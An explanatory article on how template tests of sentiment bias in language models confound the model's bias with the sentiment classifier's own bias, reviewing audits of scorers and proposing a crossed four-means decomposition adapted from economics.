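# Separating a language model's bias from the sentiment classifier's bias in template tests

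## How a template test of sentiment works and where two biases enter

A template test of sentiment checks whether a language model writes more favourably about some groups of people than about others. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns from large amounts of human writing and picks up the associations in it. To test for these associations, a researcher repeatedly gives the model the same sentence opening, changing only the name of the group. A second program, the sentiment classifier, then rates each resulting text as positive or negative. If the texts about one group get lower ratings, researchers usually conclude that the language model is biased against that group.

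That conclusion assumes the second program is unbiased. But the program may rate the same text lower simply because the text names a certain group, and then the ratings will differ even if the language model treats the groups alike.

A template is a sentence opening with a slot for a group. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses templates such as "XYZ worked as" and replaces XYZ with "The woman", "The Black person" or "The gay person". The words that fill the slot are the identity term, and the text the model adds is the continuation. Because the rest of the opening stays fixed, a systematic difference between two sets of continuations must come from the identity term.

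The scorer is the program that does the rating. Often it is a sentiment classifier, trained on texts with known labels (positive, negative, sometimes neutral) to predict the label of a new text. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* describes a commercial service that returns a score between −1 and 1 for the overall emotional leaning of a text, and a separate magnitude for how much emotion the text contains. The Gettysburg Address gets 0.2, although its first sentence alone gets 0.8. Even apart from any bias, the score is coarse, because a value near zero can mean a flat text or one whose strong feelings cancel out, and angry and sad texts both count as negative.

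### Baker and accountant

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out a form of the test that later studies and software packages adopted. Their opening example uses the template "My friend is a/an [occupation], and we". They had GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, write 1,000 continuations with "baker" in the slot and 1,000 with "accountant", then scored all 2,000 texts with Google's sentiment service. The baker texts tended to score higher. The distance between the two sets of scores, on a measure explained below, was 0.13.

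The large number of continuations matters because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same opening yields a different text each time. In one of the paper's sample continuations, the friends get together to bake cookies, yet the text ends with "This really sucks". A single continuation per group would be nearly useless, and even a few dozen can mislead. Guidetti and Ryan's *From Minds to Models* (2026) put 14 questions in nine versions (eight racial categories and a control that named none) to three older GPT models, once each, and scored the answers with a Microsoft tool on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean was 0.60 for the European versions and 0.27 for the Middle Eastern ones, but each mean rested on 42 answers that varied widely, and no two categories differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

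Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a larger scale, with ten templates each for occupations, countries and first names. They sampled 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every filled template, which makes 290,000 texts per language model for the 29 occupations. They chose their ten countries by running a long list through a model and keeping those for which the model produced the most positive or most negative text, among them Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland. The average sentiment distance between these countries will therefore be larger than in a random list.

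The notation is short. Write x for a filled template, LM(x) for a continuation that the language model produces from it, and f for the scorer. The score is then

S(x) = f(LM(x)).

Because LM(x) varies from one sample to the next, S(x) varies too, and repeated sampling gives a distribution of scores, P(x). Replacing the identity term in x, for example "baker" with "accountant", gives a counterpart x̃, and the test compares P(x) with P(x̃). This comparison uses only the scores f assigns to the language model's text, not the text itself. The 0.13 therefore depends on both GPT-2 and Google's service, and a different f applied to the same 2,000 texts would give a different number.

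A recent experiment suggests how much results can depend on f. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) asked whether giving a model a personality ("act as someone who…") changes the sentiment gaps between groups in its writing. They scored texts from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 mainly with VADER, which uses a word list and rules, and then rescored a sample with another language model. The two scorers agreed on whether a personality made the writing more or less positive overall in 75.7% of 144 comparisons. They agreed on whether it widened or narrowed the gap between groups in 54.2%, not much better than chance. Part of that disagreement is probably noise, since most changes in the gap were too small to distinguish from zero, and even two unbiased scorers would often disagree on the sign of such a small change. Still, a researcher who used only one scorer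 would have reported its signs as the result.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of scores

The simplest comparison is the raw gap, the difference between the two mean scores. Huang and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each set of scores is a pile of earth spread along the scale from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models (2026)* also applies this measure to survey answers from people and models, because it counts a shift to the neighbouring answer as smaller than a shift across the whole scale.

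There is a second way to arrive at the same number. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and call every text that scores above it positive. The two groups will have different shares of positive texts. Take the absolute difference between the shares, and average it over all possible thresholds:

W₁(P, Q) = average over τ from 0 to 1 of | share of P above τ − share of Q above τ |.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that this average equals the least total movement of scores. The measure suits fairness work because nobody has to choose in advance the score at which "positive" begins.

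An example with two texts per group shows that both versions give the same result. Suppose the baker texts score 0.6 and 0.9, and the accountant texts score 0.5 and 0.7. Moving 0.6 to 0.5 covers 0.1 and moving 0.9 to 0.7 covers 0.2, so the average movement is 0.15. In the other version, the shares differ by one half for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, by nothing between 0.6 and 0.7, and by one half between 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying each difference by the width of its interval and adding the results gives half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, which is also 0.15.

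The raw gap here is also 0.15, but the two measures can differ. If one group's texts score 0.2 and 0.8 and the other's both score 0.5, the means are equal but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.3. The distance is never smaller than the raw gap, and it reflects differences in spread that the means do not. It doesn't show which group came out worse, so a reader also needs the means or a plot. It is also almost never exactly zero, because two random batches of text from the same prompt will differ a little. Huang and colleagues therefore call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment when the distance stays below some small tolerance ε for every swap of identity terms, and they leave the choice of ε open.

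They then built two summary scores on the distance, and for both of them lower is better. The individual fairness score takes each template separately, measures the distance for every pair of identity terms, and averages the lot. With M templates and K identity terms,

I.F. = 2 / (M · K · (K − 1)) × the sum of W₁(P(x), P(x̃)) over all templates and all pairs.

For 29 occupations there are 406 pairs, so ten templates give 4,060 distances to average. The group fairness score pools all the texts for a group across templates and compares that pool with the pool of everything:

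G.F. = 1 / K × the sum over groups a of W₁(P_a, P_all).

Each country or occupation counts as its own group, while first names are divided into two groups, male and female. The individual and group scores can't be compared directly. If baker and accountant were the only two groups and the template about the friend were the only template, the individual score would be 0.13 and the group score exactly half that, because each group makes up half of the pool it is compared with. Pooling templates can also hide differences, since a group that does better than average in one template and worse in another may look close to average in the group score.

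Averaging over the 4,060 distances removes much of the sampling noise but none of the scorer bias, because every distance uses the same f, with the same bias each time.

### The same content with two scores

In 2017 a reporter typed short sentences into Google's sentiment service, which produced the baker and accountant scores two years later. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reports that "I'm straight" scored 0 and "I'm gay" scored −0.2. Neither sentence praises or complains about anything, and no language model wrote them. They differ only in the identity term, yet their scores differ. ("I'm homosexual", which states the same fact as "I'm gay", scored −0.4.) Google confirmed the problem and promised to correct that case, so the figures describe the service as it stood in 2017 and shouldn't be subtracted from the 0.13. A difference of 0.2 on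 Google's scale from −1 to 1 is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 in the formulas above, slightly less than the whole difference between baker and accountant. In a longer text, a single word would presumably affect the score less.

Suppose a template test uses such a scorer, which takes 0.1 off any text that names group B and leaves texts about group A alone. If the language model writes equally positively about both groups, the test will show a raw gap of 0.1, all of it due to the scorer. If the model's texts about B are in fact 0.05 less positive, the measured gap is 0.15, three times the true one. If the model favours B by 0.1, the measured gap is zero.

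The last case can also hide text that is hostile to a minority, because scorers sometimes rate sentences about a minority more positively than sentences about the majority. The original story, Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), reported that the analyzer scored "I'm a Jew" slightly negative, "I'm Christian" positive, and "I'm a Sikh" more positive than either. A language model tested with that scorer could have written somewhat worse things about Sikhs than about Christians and still passed. A small measured gap is therefore no more reliable than a large one.

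For the scorer to respond to an identity term, the term has to be in the text it scores. The obvious route is the filled template itself, if the tester scores the opening together with the continuation. Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, ran their analysis both with and without the opening for just this reason. Yet cutting the opening off closes only part of the route, because language models repeat the term. Huang and colleagues counted how often, for two models of their own before any attempt to reduce bias:

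| What fills the slot | Continuations that mention it, model trained on news | Continuations that mention it, model trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 9.9% | 24.3% |
| Country | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| First name | 28.0% | 53.5% |

So even when the scorer never sees the template, a tenth to half of the continuations it scores can contain the identity term. Continuations can also contain related words. In the same paper, the words that most distinguish the Iceland texts from the Chile texts include "Icelandic", and those that distinguish the sheriff texts include "police" and "officers". A scorer may well have learned to adjust its scores for these words too.

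Researchers knew about the problem early on, but the measure still came into general use. Huang and colleagues admit in a footnote that their classifier may have biases, which is why they compared several scorers and collected some human ratings. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a widely used survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, warns that a bias measure is unreliable if the classifier it uses is biased.

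### What developers do with the score

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software package for AI systems that have to pass governance audits, maintained by staff of the American health company CVS Health. The package inserts each group into the prompts, collects the responses and computes the sentiment differences using Huang and colleagues' method. It scores sentiment with VADER by default, but users can choose another scorer. The companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), calls the Wasserstein-1 version "counterfactual sentiment parity". After a company runs the package on its own product, someone still has to decide whether the resulting number is good enough.

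Other developers train on the score, and here scorer bias does more lasting damage. Huang and colleagues did so in three steps:

1. They trained a language model in the ordinary way.
2. They had Google's service label the training text, kept the strongly positive and strongly negative sentences (about 29 million in the news collection), and taught a small classifier to predict those labels from the language model's internal state.
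3. They continued training on passages that contain an identity term. For each one they swapped the term for another and penalised the model whenever the small classifier gave different readings for the two versions.

The measured gaps shrank, usually more under heavier penalties. But in the news model, the share of occupation continuations that stayed close in meaning to their opening fell from 17.9% to 8.4% under the heaviest penalty. Continuations lost even more relevance at an extreme setting of a related method, which pulls the model's internal states together without using a sentiment classifier. The model wrote nearly the same irrelevant sentence about a new job as a sheriff and a new job as a designer.

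Accepting that tradeoff makes sense if the gap comes from the model. But suppose the model is fair and the gap comes from the earlier scorer, which takes 0.1 off every text naming group B. If a developer trains the model until the measured gap is zero, the model can get there by writing about B more warmly than about A, by 0.1. The training would then have introduced a bias, and the model would pass the developer's test as fair. If the scorer instead hides a real gap, the developer sees no reason to train the model.

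The practice continues with newer training methods. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) rewards a language model for text that a classifier labels neutral rather than biased, so the classifier scores bias directly instead of sentiment. Because the classifier reaches an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.997, the paper treats its output as a reliable approximation of ethical neutrality. That conclusion seems premature, because the F1 score measures how well the classifier reproduces the labels in its data. If most of the biased examples in those data mention the same few groups, a classifier can score almost perfectly by reacting to the groups' names, and it would then also penalise harmless sentences about them.

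## How identity terms change a scorer's output

The 2017 comparison of "I'm straight" with "I'm gay" was a very small audit of a scorer. An audit leaves the language model out. The researcher takes a sentence s, fills it with identity term a and records the score, then fills it with b and records the score again:

d = f(s with a) − f(s with b).

The two filled sentences form a counterfactual pair. They differ only in the identity term, so that term causes any difference d between their scores. One pair may be unrepresentative, so an audit examines both the mean and the spread of d over hundreds or thousands of pairs. A scorer that adds 0.2 for women in half of the sentences and subtracts 0.2 in the other half has a mean d of zero, even though gender strongly affects its scores.

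The method assumes that a fair scorer would give both versions the same score. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) states this as a formal rule that the scorer must return the same result for two texts that differ only in a protected feature such as gender. Its program turns film reviews and tweets into templates. To keep everything else the same when it changes Jake to Julia, it also has to find every "he" and "his" that refers to Jake. A swap can also change what the sentence claims, and then a different score may be correct.

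### Two hundred systems, one set of sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, audited 219 submissions to a competition in which fifty teams built systems to predict how strongly a tweet expresses anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive it is overall (its valence). Besides the ordinary test tweets, each team had to score a second file without being told where it came from. The organisers explained the file's purpose only after the competition, so no team could tune a system to pass the bias test.

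The Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 short sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and the other four do not, as in "I saw my son in the market". The slot for the person takes either a phrase such as "my daughter" or a first name common among African Americans or European Americans. For each submitted system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, then tested whether the mean difference differed significantly from zero.

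Valence is the task closest to a template test of sentiment. Of its 36 submissions, 22 scored the sentences about women consistently higher, nine scored those about men higher, and five showed no significant difference. For race, 29 scored the sentences with European American names higher, and four scored those with African American names higher. Across all five tasks, at least three quarters of the submissions gave one gender consistently higher scores, and the share that did so for one race was higher on average.

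The differences were mostly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for submissions with a significant bias was at most 0.03, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. The net effect is smaller than 0.03 because the paper averages the pairs that favour women separately from the pairs that favour men. In the valence submissions that leaned towards women, the average difference was 0.023 for pairs favouring women and 0.013 for pairs favouring men. These partly offset each other, so the overall mean must be below 0.023.

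A submission with no significant gender bias could still score individual sentences differently by gender. In the anger task, the 12 such submissions had average differences of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice those of the submissions with significant bias, but the differences cancelled out over 1,584 pairs. They would be much less likely to cancel in a test with ten templates. Most submissions with no significant bias also did poorly on the real tweets, so choosing a scorer because it passes this test could mean choosing a bad one.

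Sentences with no emotion word are relevant because language models often write flat, factual continuations. Among the valence submissions that significantly favoured women, the average difference was 0.039 on these sentences, compared with 0.023 on the full set. The word for the person apparently affects the score more when the sentence contains little else that could affect it. Far fewer submissions showed a significant difference on these sentences, partly because only 44 comparisons remained.

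### Where the reactions come from

In the simplest kind of classifier, every word has a weight, and the score depends on the sum of the weights. Suppose 100 training texts contain the word "immigrant" and 70 of them are negative, because most are complaints about politics. Treating the word as a sign of a negative text then reduces errors, so training gives it a negative weight. Training does not distinguish words that express a feeling from words that often appear near them. The weight therefore also lowers the score of a neutral sentence such as "The immigrant bought some bread".

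Kiritchenko and Mohammad's audit included a baseline system that used only the words in the training tweets. The range of its score differences on the gender pairs was between 0.09 and 0.2, depending on the task, so the tweets alone were enough to make its scores vary with gender. On the race pairs, the range was under 0.002, presumably because names such as Latisha and Torrance were rare in the tweets. The other systems' range on race reached 0.15 for valence, and much of their sensitivity to race probably came from word lists or from models trained on other text.

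Most newer classifiers are built by taking a language model pre-trained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested 400 words that a human-made lexicon lists as neutral. In one test, they added a word to a review 5, 10 or 15 times and checked whether the predicted sentiment changed. About 39% of the neutral words leaned positive or negative. The other test measured how strongly a model associates a word with good or bad reviews. In that test, fine-tuning more than doubled the number of leaning words in a smaller model and more than tripled it in a larger one. These were ordinary words, so the results show that a neutral word can acquire a sentiment, but they don't measure the size of the effect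 for any identity group.

Pre-training can also reduce this bias. For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to adapt the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. They trained simple word-based classifiers and pre-trained ones on the same Amazon reviews, with ratings from 1 to 5. The word-based classifiers were the most biased in every language. The German one, for example, often switched its rating from "very positive" to "very negative" when the sentence named a minority. The pre-trained classifiers instead made many small changes in rating, which partly cancelled out.

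With classifier type, amount of data and subject matter held constant, the English classifiers tended to be less biased than those for other languages. An audit in English is therefore weak evidence about a scorer for German or Japanese. The German test is also harder to interpret because it usually leaves the majority unnamed, comparing, for example, "ihm" (him) with "dem Türken" (the Turk). This avoids an unnatural sentence about "the German", but a drop in score could result from mentioning Turks in particular or from mentioning any nationality.

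The labelled examples and the pre-trained model also interact. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, combined each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets with each of two pre-trained models to make 38 classifiers. Of these, 61% scored male identities higher and 24% scored female identities higher. Two of the datasets produced a classifier that favoured women with one pre-trained model and one that favoured men with the other, so the dataset alone did not determine the direction of the bias.

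Bengali has two common words for water, one usual in Bangladesh and the other in India. One of the 38 classifiers that Das and colleagues tested gave "Water is an important element of the environment" a score of 0.98 with the Bangladeshi word and 0.11 with the Indian one. An audit that swaps only the names of groups can therefore miss score changes caused by words associated with a group. An audit that compares only positive and negative labels can also miss a lot. Das and colleagues found a gender bias in 24% of the classifiers when they compared labels, and in 85% when they compared numerical scores.

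### Audits of classifiers that people download

Short handmade sentences are easy to control but look little like the text a language model writes. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, therefore have a language model write the test sentences. The tester enters a type of bias and the groups, for instance religion with Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh. The language model then works through these steps:

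1. It lists concepts that stereotypes attach to each group.
2. It writes sentences that combine a group with a concept.
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups.
4. It paraphrases the sentences with different words and structures, and adds new ones on other topics.

Kardkovács and colleagues ran the results through 14 popular classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A test case counts as failed if the label changes between groups or the score moves by more than 0.2. The failure rates of four of the classifiers show how far apart such scorers can be:

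| Classifier | Gender | Religion | Nationality | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on film reviews | 3.5% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| DistilBERT, multilingual | 5.8% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 21.6% |
| Twitter-RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 10.9% | 26.4% | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| dejanseo/sentiment | 19.0% | 47.7% | 22.8% | 50.4% |

The low figures for scorers trained on film reviews are relevant because such scorers are still in use. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) follows Huang and colleagues in scoring continuations with a BERT classifier trained on sentences from the same collection of film reviews. The low figures may partly reflect the number of labels, since a classifier with two labels has fewer ways to change its output than one with three or more.

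The columns are hard to compare because a case fails if any two of its versions differ, and a case about religion can have four versions while a case about gender has two. Religion would produce more failures even if the classifiers reacted equally to both.

Some of the failures are also caused by flaws in the test. One case that the paper lists as exposing bias in several classifiers compares a blind student who makes "tactile paintings" with an autistic student who makes "vibrant paintings". "Vibrant" is a positive word, so a higher score for the second sentence isn't evidence of bias. The team discarded many bad cases automatically and another 635 by hand, but missed this one. The failure rates probably overstate scorer bias somewhat, though hardly by enough to explain a tenfold difference between classifiers on the same religion cases.

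*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) used real text instead of invented sentences, replacing the people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from different countries. With Moroccan names, a widely used emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets as angry than it had with the original names. The sentiment classifier, then downloaded more than four million times a month, labelled 7.9% more tweets as negative with Indian names, but also 5.4% more with British names. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the swap itself makes a tweet slightly unnatural, so it is fairer to compare two swapped versions with each other, which shows a much smaller effect.

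In one study, a sentiment classifier scored a tweet as slightly more positive when the name in it made the tweet less surprising to the underlying pre-trained model. The correlation was weak, about 0.14, but it suggests that a scorer can give a name a lower score because the name is rare, even if its training data contains no hostile text about the group.

The most recent large audit, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), tested word lists, trained classifiers and language models on 1.7 million posts that users had tagged with their own mood. All three made more errors on posts by men. None had information about the author's gender, so the cause must lie in how the posts were written, and swapping identity terms would not reveal it. If a language model imitates such differences when it writes as a man or as a woman, the scorer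 will misjudge the two sets of texts to different degrees, even if neither set mentions anyone's gender.

Identity swaps also work on language models that act as scorers. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies them to language models that classify hate speech.

### The scorers in bias benchmarks

Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, audited four scorers that researchers use to test language models. VADER and the multilingual DistilBERT classifier from the table above rate sentiment. Detoxify rates toxicity, which is roughly how insulting or abusive a text is. RegardV3 rates regard, which is how favourably a text presents the group it describes.

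The team took sentences that a dataset labels as stereotypes and added a group and a short phrase to the front. For example, "The Finnish man was very energetic" became "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic", with other versions for "Females" and "Non-binaries". The mean scores for race and religion are below. For the three trained classifiers, a higher score means a more negative or more toxic rating.

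| Group in front of the sentence | RegardV3 | Detoxify | DistilBERT | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacks | 0.489 | 0.267 | 0.565 | 0.079 |
| Whites | 0.480 | 0.096 | 0.542 | 0.079 |
| Asians | 0.457 | 0.098 | 0.522 | 0.079 |
| Atheists | 0.673 | 0.118 | 0.539 | 0.090 |
| Jews | 0.528 | 0.179 | 0.558 | 0.090 |
| Muslims | 0.525 | 0.105 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| Christians | 0.510 | 0.099 | 0.557 | 0.090 |

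For gender and profession, each scorer's highest and lowest group scores differed by at most 0.031. VADER's only difference in any category was 0.003, between "construction workers" and the other professions, probably because that term is two words long and makes the negative words a smaller share of the sentence.

The paper calls RegardV3 the most biased of the four, with the largest disparities, especially for race and religion. Its own figures support this only for religion. For race, the gap between the highest and lowest group is 0.171 for Detoxify, 0.043 for DistilBERT and 0.032 for RegardV3. The paper also divides the lowest group's score by the highest, and on that measure Detoxify is the most uneven in all four categories. (Ratios make small scores look dramatic, however: Detoxify's ratio of 0.62 for gender comes from scores of 0.050 and 0.081.)

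RegardV3's gap for religion depends on the word "Atheists". Without it, the remaining groups score within 0.018 of each other. A possible reason is the classifier's training data. *BOLD* (2021), a benchmark for language models, did not use the original regard classifier for religion because that classifier was trained on texts about gender, race and sexual orientation.

A bigger difficulty is that the phrase before the stereotype presents the named group as believing it. If the stereotype is about women, "Males usually think that" makes the sentence a report of men's prejudice, while "Females usually think that" makes it a report of how women see themselves. A careful human reader might rate the two differently, so a difference in score is no longer clear evidence of scorer bias. The same problem arises when a sentence attributes a stereotype about believers to atheists. The neutral templates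 of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, such as "I saw [person] in the market", don't have this problem.

The phrase may explain some of Detoxify's result for "Blacks". But "Asians" and "Whites" also change who is talking about whom, and they score almost the same, while "Blacks" scores nearly three times as high as either. The word itself seems a more likely cause. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) likewise found a toxicity classifier oversensitive to certain identity terms in neutral sentences. The plural noun may add to the effect, since many people consider "Blacks" derogatory and it probably appears in many hostile comments. Template tests more often use "The Black person", which could shift the score less. Demchak and colleagues give neither the number of sentences behind each mean nor a margin of error.

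They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score. Putting "Teachers" in front of "He was a butcher for 30 years before retiring" raised RegardV3's negative score considerably, while "Bankers" hardly changed it. Yet the means over all sentences were 0.340 for teachers and 0.334 for bankers. They had chosen the butcher sentence because its scores varied so much, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect.

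### How the shifts compare with measured gaps

In Huang and colleagues' opening example, the scores for "baker" and "accountant" differed by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detoxify's shift for race and RegardV3's for religion are both larger, but neither tool measures sentiment. The sentiment classifiers' scores shifted much less on average, by at most 0.043 for DistilBERT and 0.03 for the biased submissions of 2018.

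If a share m of the continuations contains the identity term, and the term shifts the score by d, the scorer adds at most m × d to the gap, whether the gap is a difference in means or a Wasserstein-1 distance. In Huang and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained model, 24.3% of continuations repeated the occupation. At that rate, a shift of 0.043 adds at most about 0.01, and a shift of more than 0.5 would be needed to produce the whole 0.13. If the tester scores the opening too, m rises to 1 and the 0.043 shift adds up to the full 0.043.

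The classifier's reaction to the identity term alone is therefore unlikely to explain the largest sentiment gaps. Huang and colleagues also found gaps when people, rather than a classifier, rated the texts. The distance between ratings was 0.333 for 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant, and 0.291 for Libya and Iceland. Chance inflates both figures because there were so few texts.

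Recent studies report many gaps small enough that the classifier's own bias could explain them. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares three small language models using VADER, Detoxify and a regard classifier. On one set of prompts, Detoxify marked 5.3% of one model's texts about Black people as toxic, meaning they scored above 0.5, compared with 3.2% of its texts about white people. If Detoxify adds 0.17 to texts that contain the term for Black people, it marks as toxic every such text that would otherwise score between 0.33 and 0.5. If about 2% of the texts about Black people fall in that range, this alone would create the whole gap. Classifier bias is a less likely explanation for the study's VADER gaps for race, which are mostly between two and four percentage points, because VADER gave all the racial groups in Demchak and colleagues'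 audit the same score.

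## Splitting the measured gap into two parts

The estimates above take the scorer bias from audits, which used different sentences from the template test. A researcher can measure this bias more directly on the continuations from the template test. The language model has already written them, so the researcher only has to change the identity term in each text and rerun the scorer.

### Four means instead of two

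Take two groups, A and B, and sample continuations for each as usual. Then copy every text about A, putting B's term wherever A's stood, and do the reverse for the texts about B. Write m(i, j) for the mean score of the texts that the language model generated for group i, with the identity terms set to group j. Scoring the originals and the copies gives four means:

| | Terms for A | Terms for B |
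|---|---|---|
| Texts generated for A | m(A, A), original | m(A, B), swapped |
| Texts generated for B | m(B, A), swapped | m(B, B), original |

This is a crossed design, since the scorer rates each group's texts under both groups' terms. An ordinary template test produces only the two means for the original texts, and their difference is the raw gap. Adding and subtracting m(A, B) leaves that gap unchanged but splits it in two:

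m(A, A) − m(B, B) = [m(A, B) − m(B, B)] + [m(A, A) − m(A, B)].

The difference m(A, B) − m(B, B) is the model part. All the texts in it name group B, so the difference must come from what else the language model wrote. The difference m(A, A) − m(A, B) is the scorer part. It compares the scores of the same texts when they name group A and when they name group B, so only the scorer can cause it.

Adding and subtracting m(B, A) works just as well:

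m(A, A) − m(B, B) = [m(A, A) − m(B, A)] + [m(B, A) − m(B, B)].

The model part now compares texts that all name group A, and the scorer part measures the scorer's reaction on the texts generated for B. Both equations add up to the same raw gap, but they can divide it differently. Here is an invented example, with m(A, A) = 0.52, m(A, B) = 0.58, m(B, A) = 0.57 and m(B, B) = 0.62:

| | Model part | Scorer part | Raw gap |
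|---|---|---|---|
| Model part measured under B's terms | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Model part measured under A's terms | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Average of the two | −0.045 | −0.055 | −0.10 |

At least half of the 0.10 gap comes from the scorer, though in an ordinary test the whole gap would be interpreted as the language model writing less positively about A.

The two versions differ by 0.01 because A's term lowers the score of the texts about A by 0.06 and the score of the texts about B by 0.05. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of the term depends on the text around it. One possible cause comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's audit, where the word for the person often had a larger effect in sentences without an emotion word. If a language model writes less emotional texts about A than about B, the identity term will affect the scores of the texts about A more.

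Another cause is that a language model may repeat one group's term more often than the other's. In *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (Healey, Byrum and colleagues, 2025), a language model answered questions about two people, such as "the gay man" and "the straight man". It sometimes wrote "the person who" instead of the description it had been given. Swapping the terms has no effect on a text that never mentions them. Suppose replacing B's term with A's lowers a text's score by 0.1, and 60% of the texts about A mention the group but only 50% of the texts about B do. The scorer parts are then −0.06 and −0.05, as in the example.

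The crossed design is most useful when the ordinary test shows no gap. Suppose both groups' original texts average 0.60, but the texts about A average 0.66 with B's terms and the texts about B average 0.54 with A's terms. The model part is +0.06 and the scorer part is −0.06, whichever version of the split the researcher uses. The raw gap is zero because the language model favours A and the scorer favours B by the same amount.

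### The same split in economics

Economists have split wage gaps this way since 1973, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) explain it with two hospitals, H and K, in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* The death rate may be higher at H because its patients arrive sicker, because its care is worse, or both. In the notation above, m(H, K) would be the death rate of H's patients if K had treated them. The patients correspond to the generated texts, and the care to the way the scorer treats an identity term. The part of the gap due to the patients is the "explained" component, and the rest is "unexplained".

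The two missing means are easier to find with text, because a researcher with a scorer can edit the texts and score them. Economists have to estimate the means with a regression, since nobody can send H's patients to K and count how many die.

But we still have to choose between the two versions, and in economics that choice can reverse the conclusion. Quintero and colleagues compared death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a much more complex pre-trained model, it did so in 76 subsets. Only two of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

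In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, they reduced it by 0.7 points, though this was not distinguishable from zero. Depending on the reference group, a doctor could conclude from the same data that the men arrived in worse condition or that they did not. Quintero and colleagues also show that such reversals aren't just caused by small samples or a badly chosen regression.

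The two versions of the model part differ by exactly the interaction, so they can have opposite signs only if the interaction is larger in magnitude than either of them. The interaction in the invented example, −0.01, is far too small for that. Because larger interactions are possible, Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. They object to reporting only the average because it hides any difference in sign.

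For swapped text, though, the average has an advantage that it lacks in economics, because it can cancel an error caused by swapping. As Barriere and Cifuentes suspected, a swap may make a text slightly unnatural, whatever the new name is. Suppose this lowers the score of every swapped text by 0.02. Then m(A, B) and m(B, A) are both 0.02 too low. The model part is 0.02 too low under B's terms and 0.02 too high under A's, so the average is correct. The interaction is 0.04 too high, so a clearly positive interaction may be a sign that the swaps made the texts unnatural. It is probably best to publish all four means, so that readers can calculate either version and the average.

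*Decomposition methods*, by Giesecke and Jann, also describes a three-part version that reports the interaction separately and measures both effects from the same starting group. Starting from group B, the invented gap of −0.10 consists of −0.04 from the model, −0.05 from the scorer and −0.01 from the interaction. Starting from group A, the figures are −0.05, −0.06 and +0.01. This keeps the interaction out of both bias estimates, but the numbers still depend on the starting group.

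### The closest existing studies

No study seems to have measured all four means on generated text, so the crossed design is an adaptation of the economists' method, not an established bias test. *FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) comes closest. It gave six language models, all from 2023 or earlier, openings such as "John is a man working as a counselor" and the same openings about Jane. Another language model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote the John texts to be about Jane. *FairPair* compares these rewritten texts with the texts that were about Jane from the start. With John as A and Jane as B, this compares m(A, B) with m(B, B), which gives the model part of the gap under B's terms.

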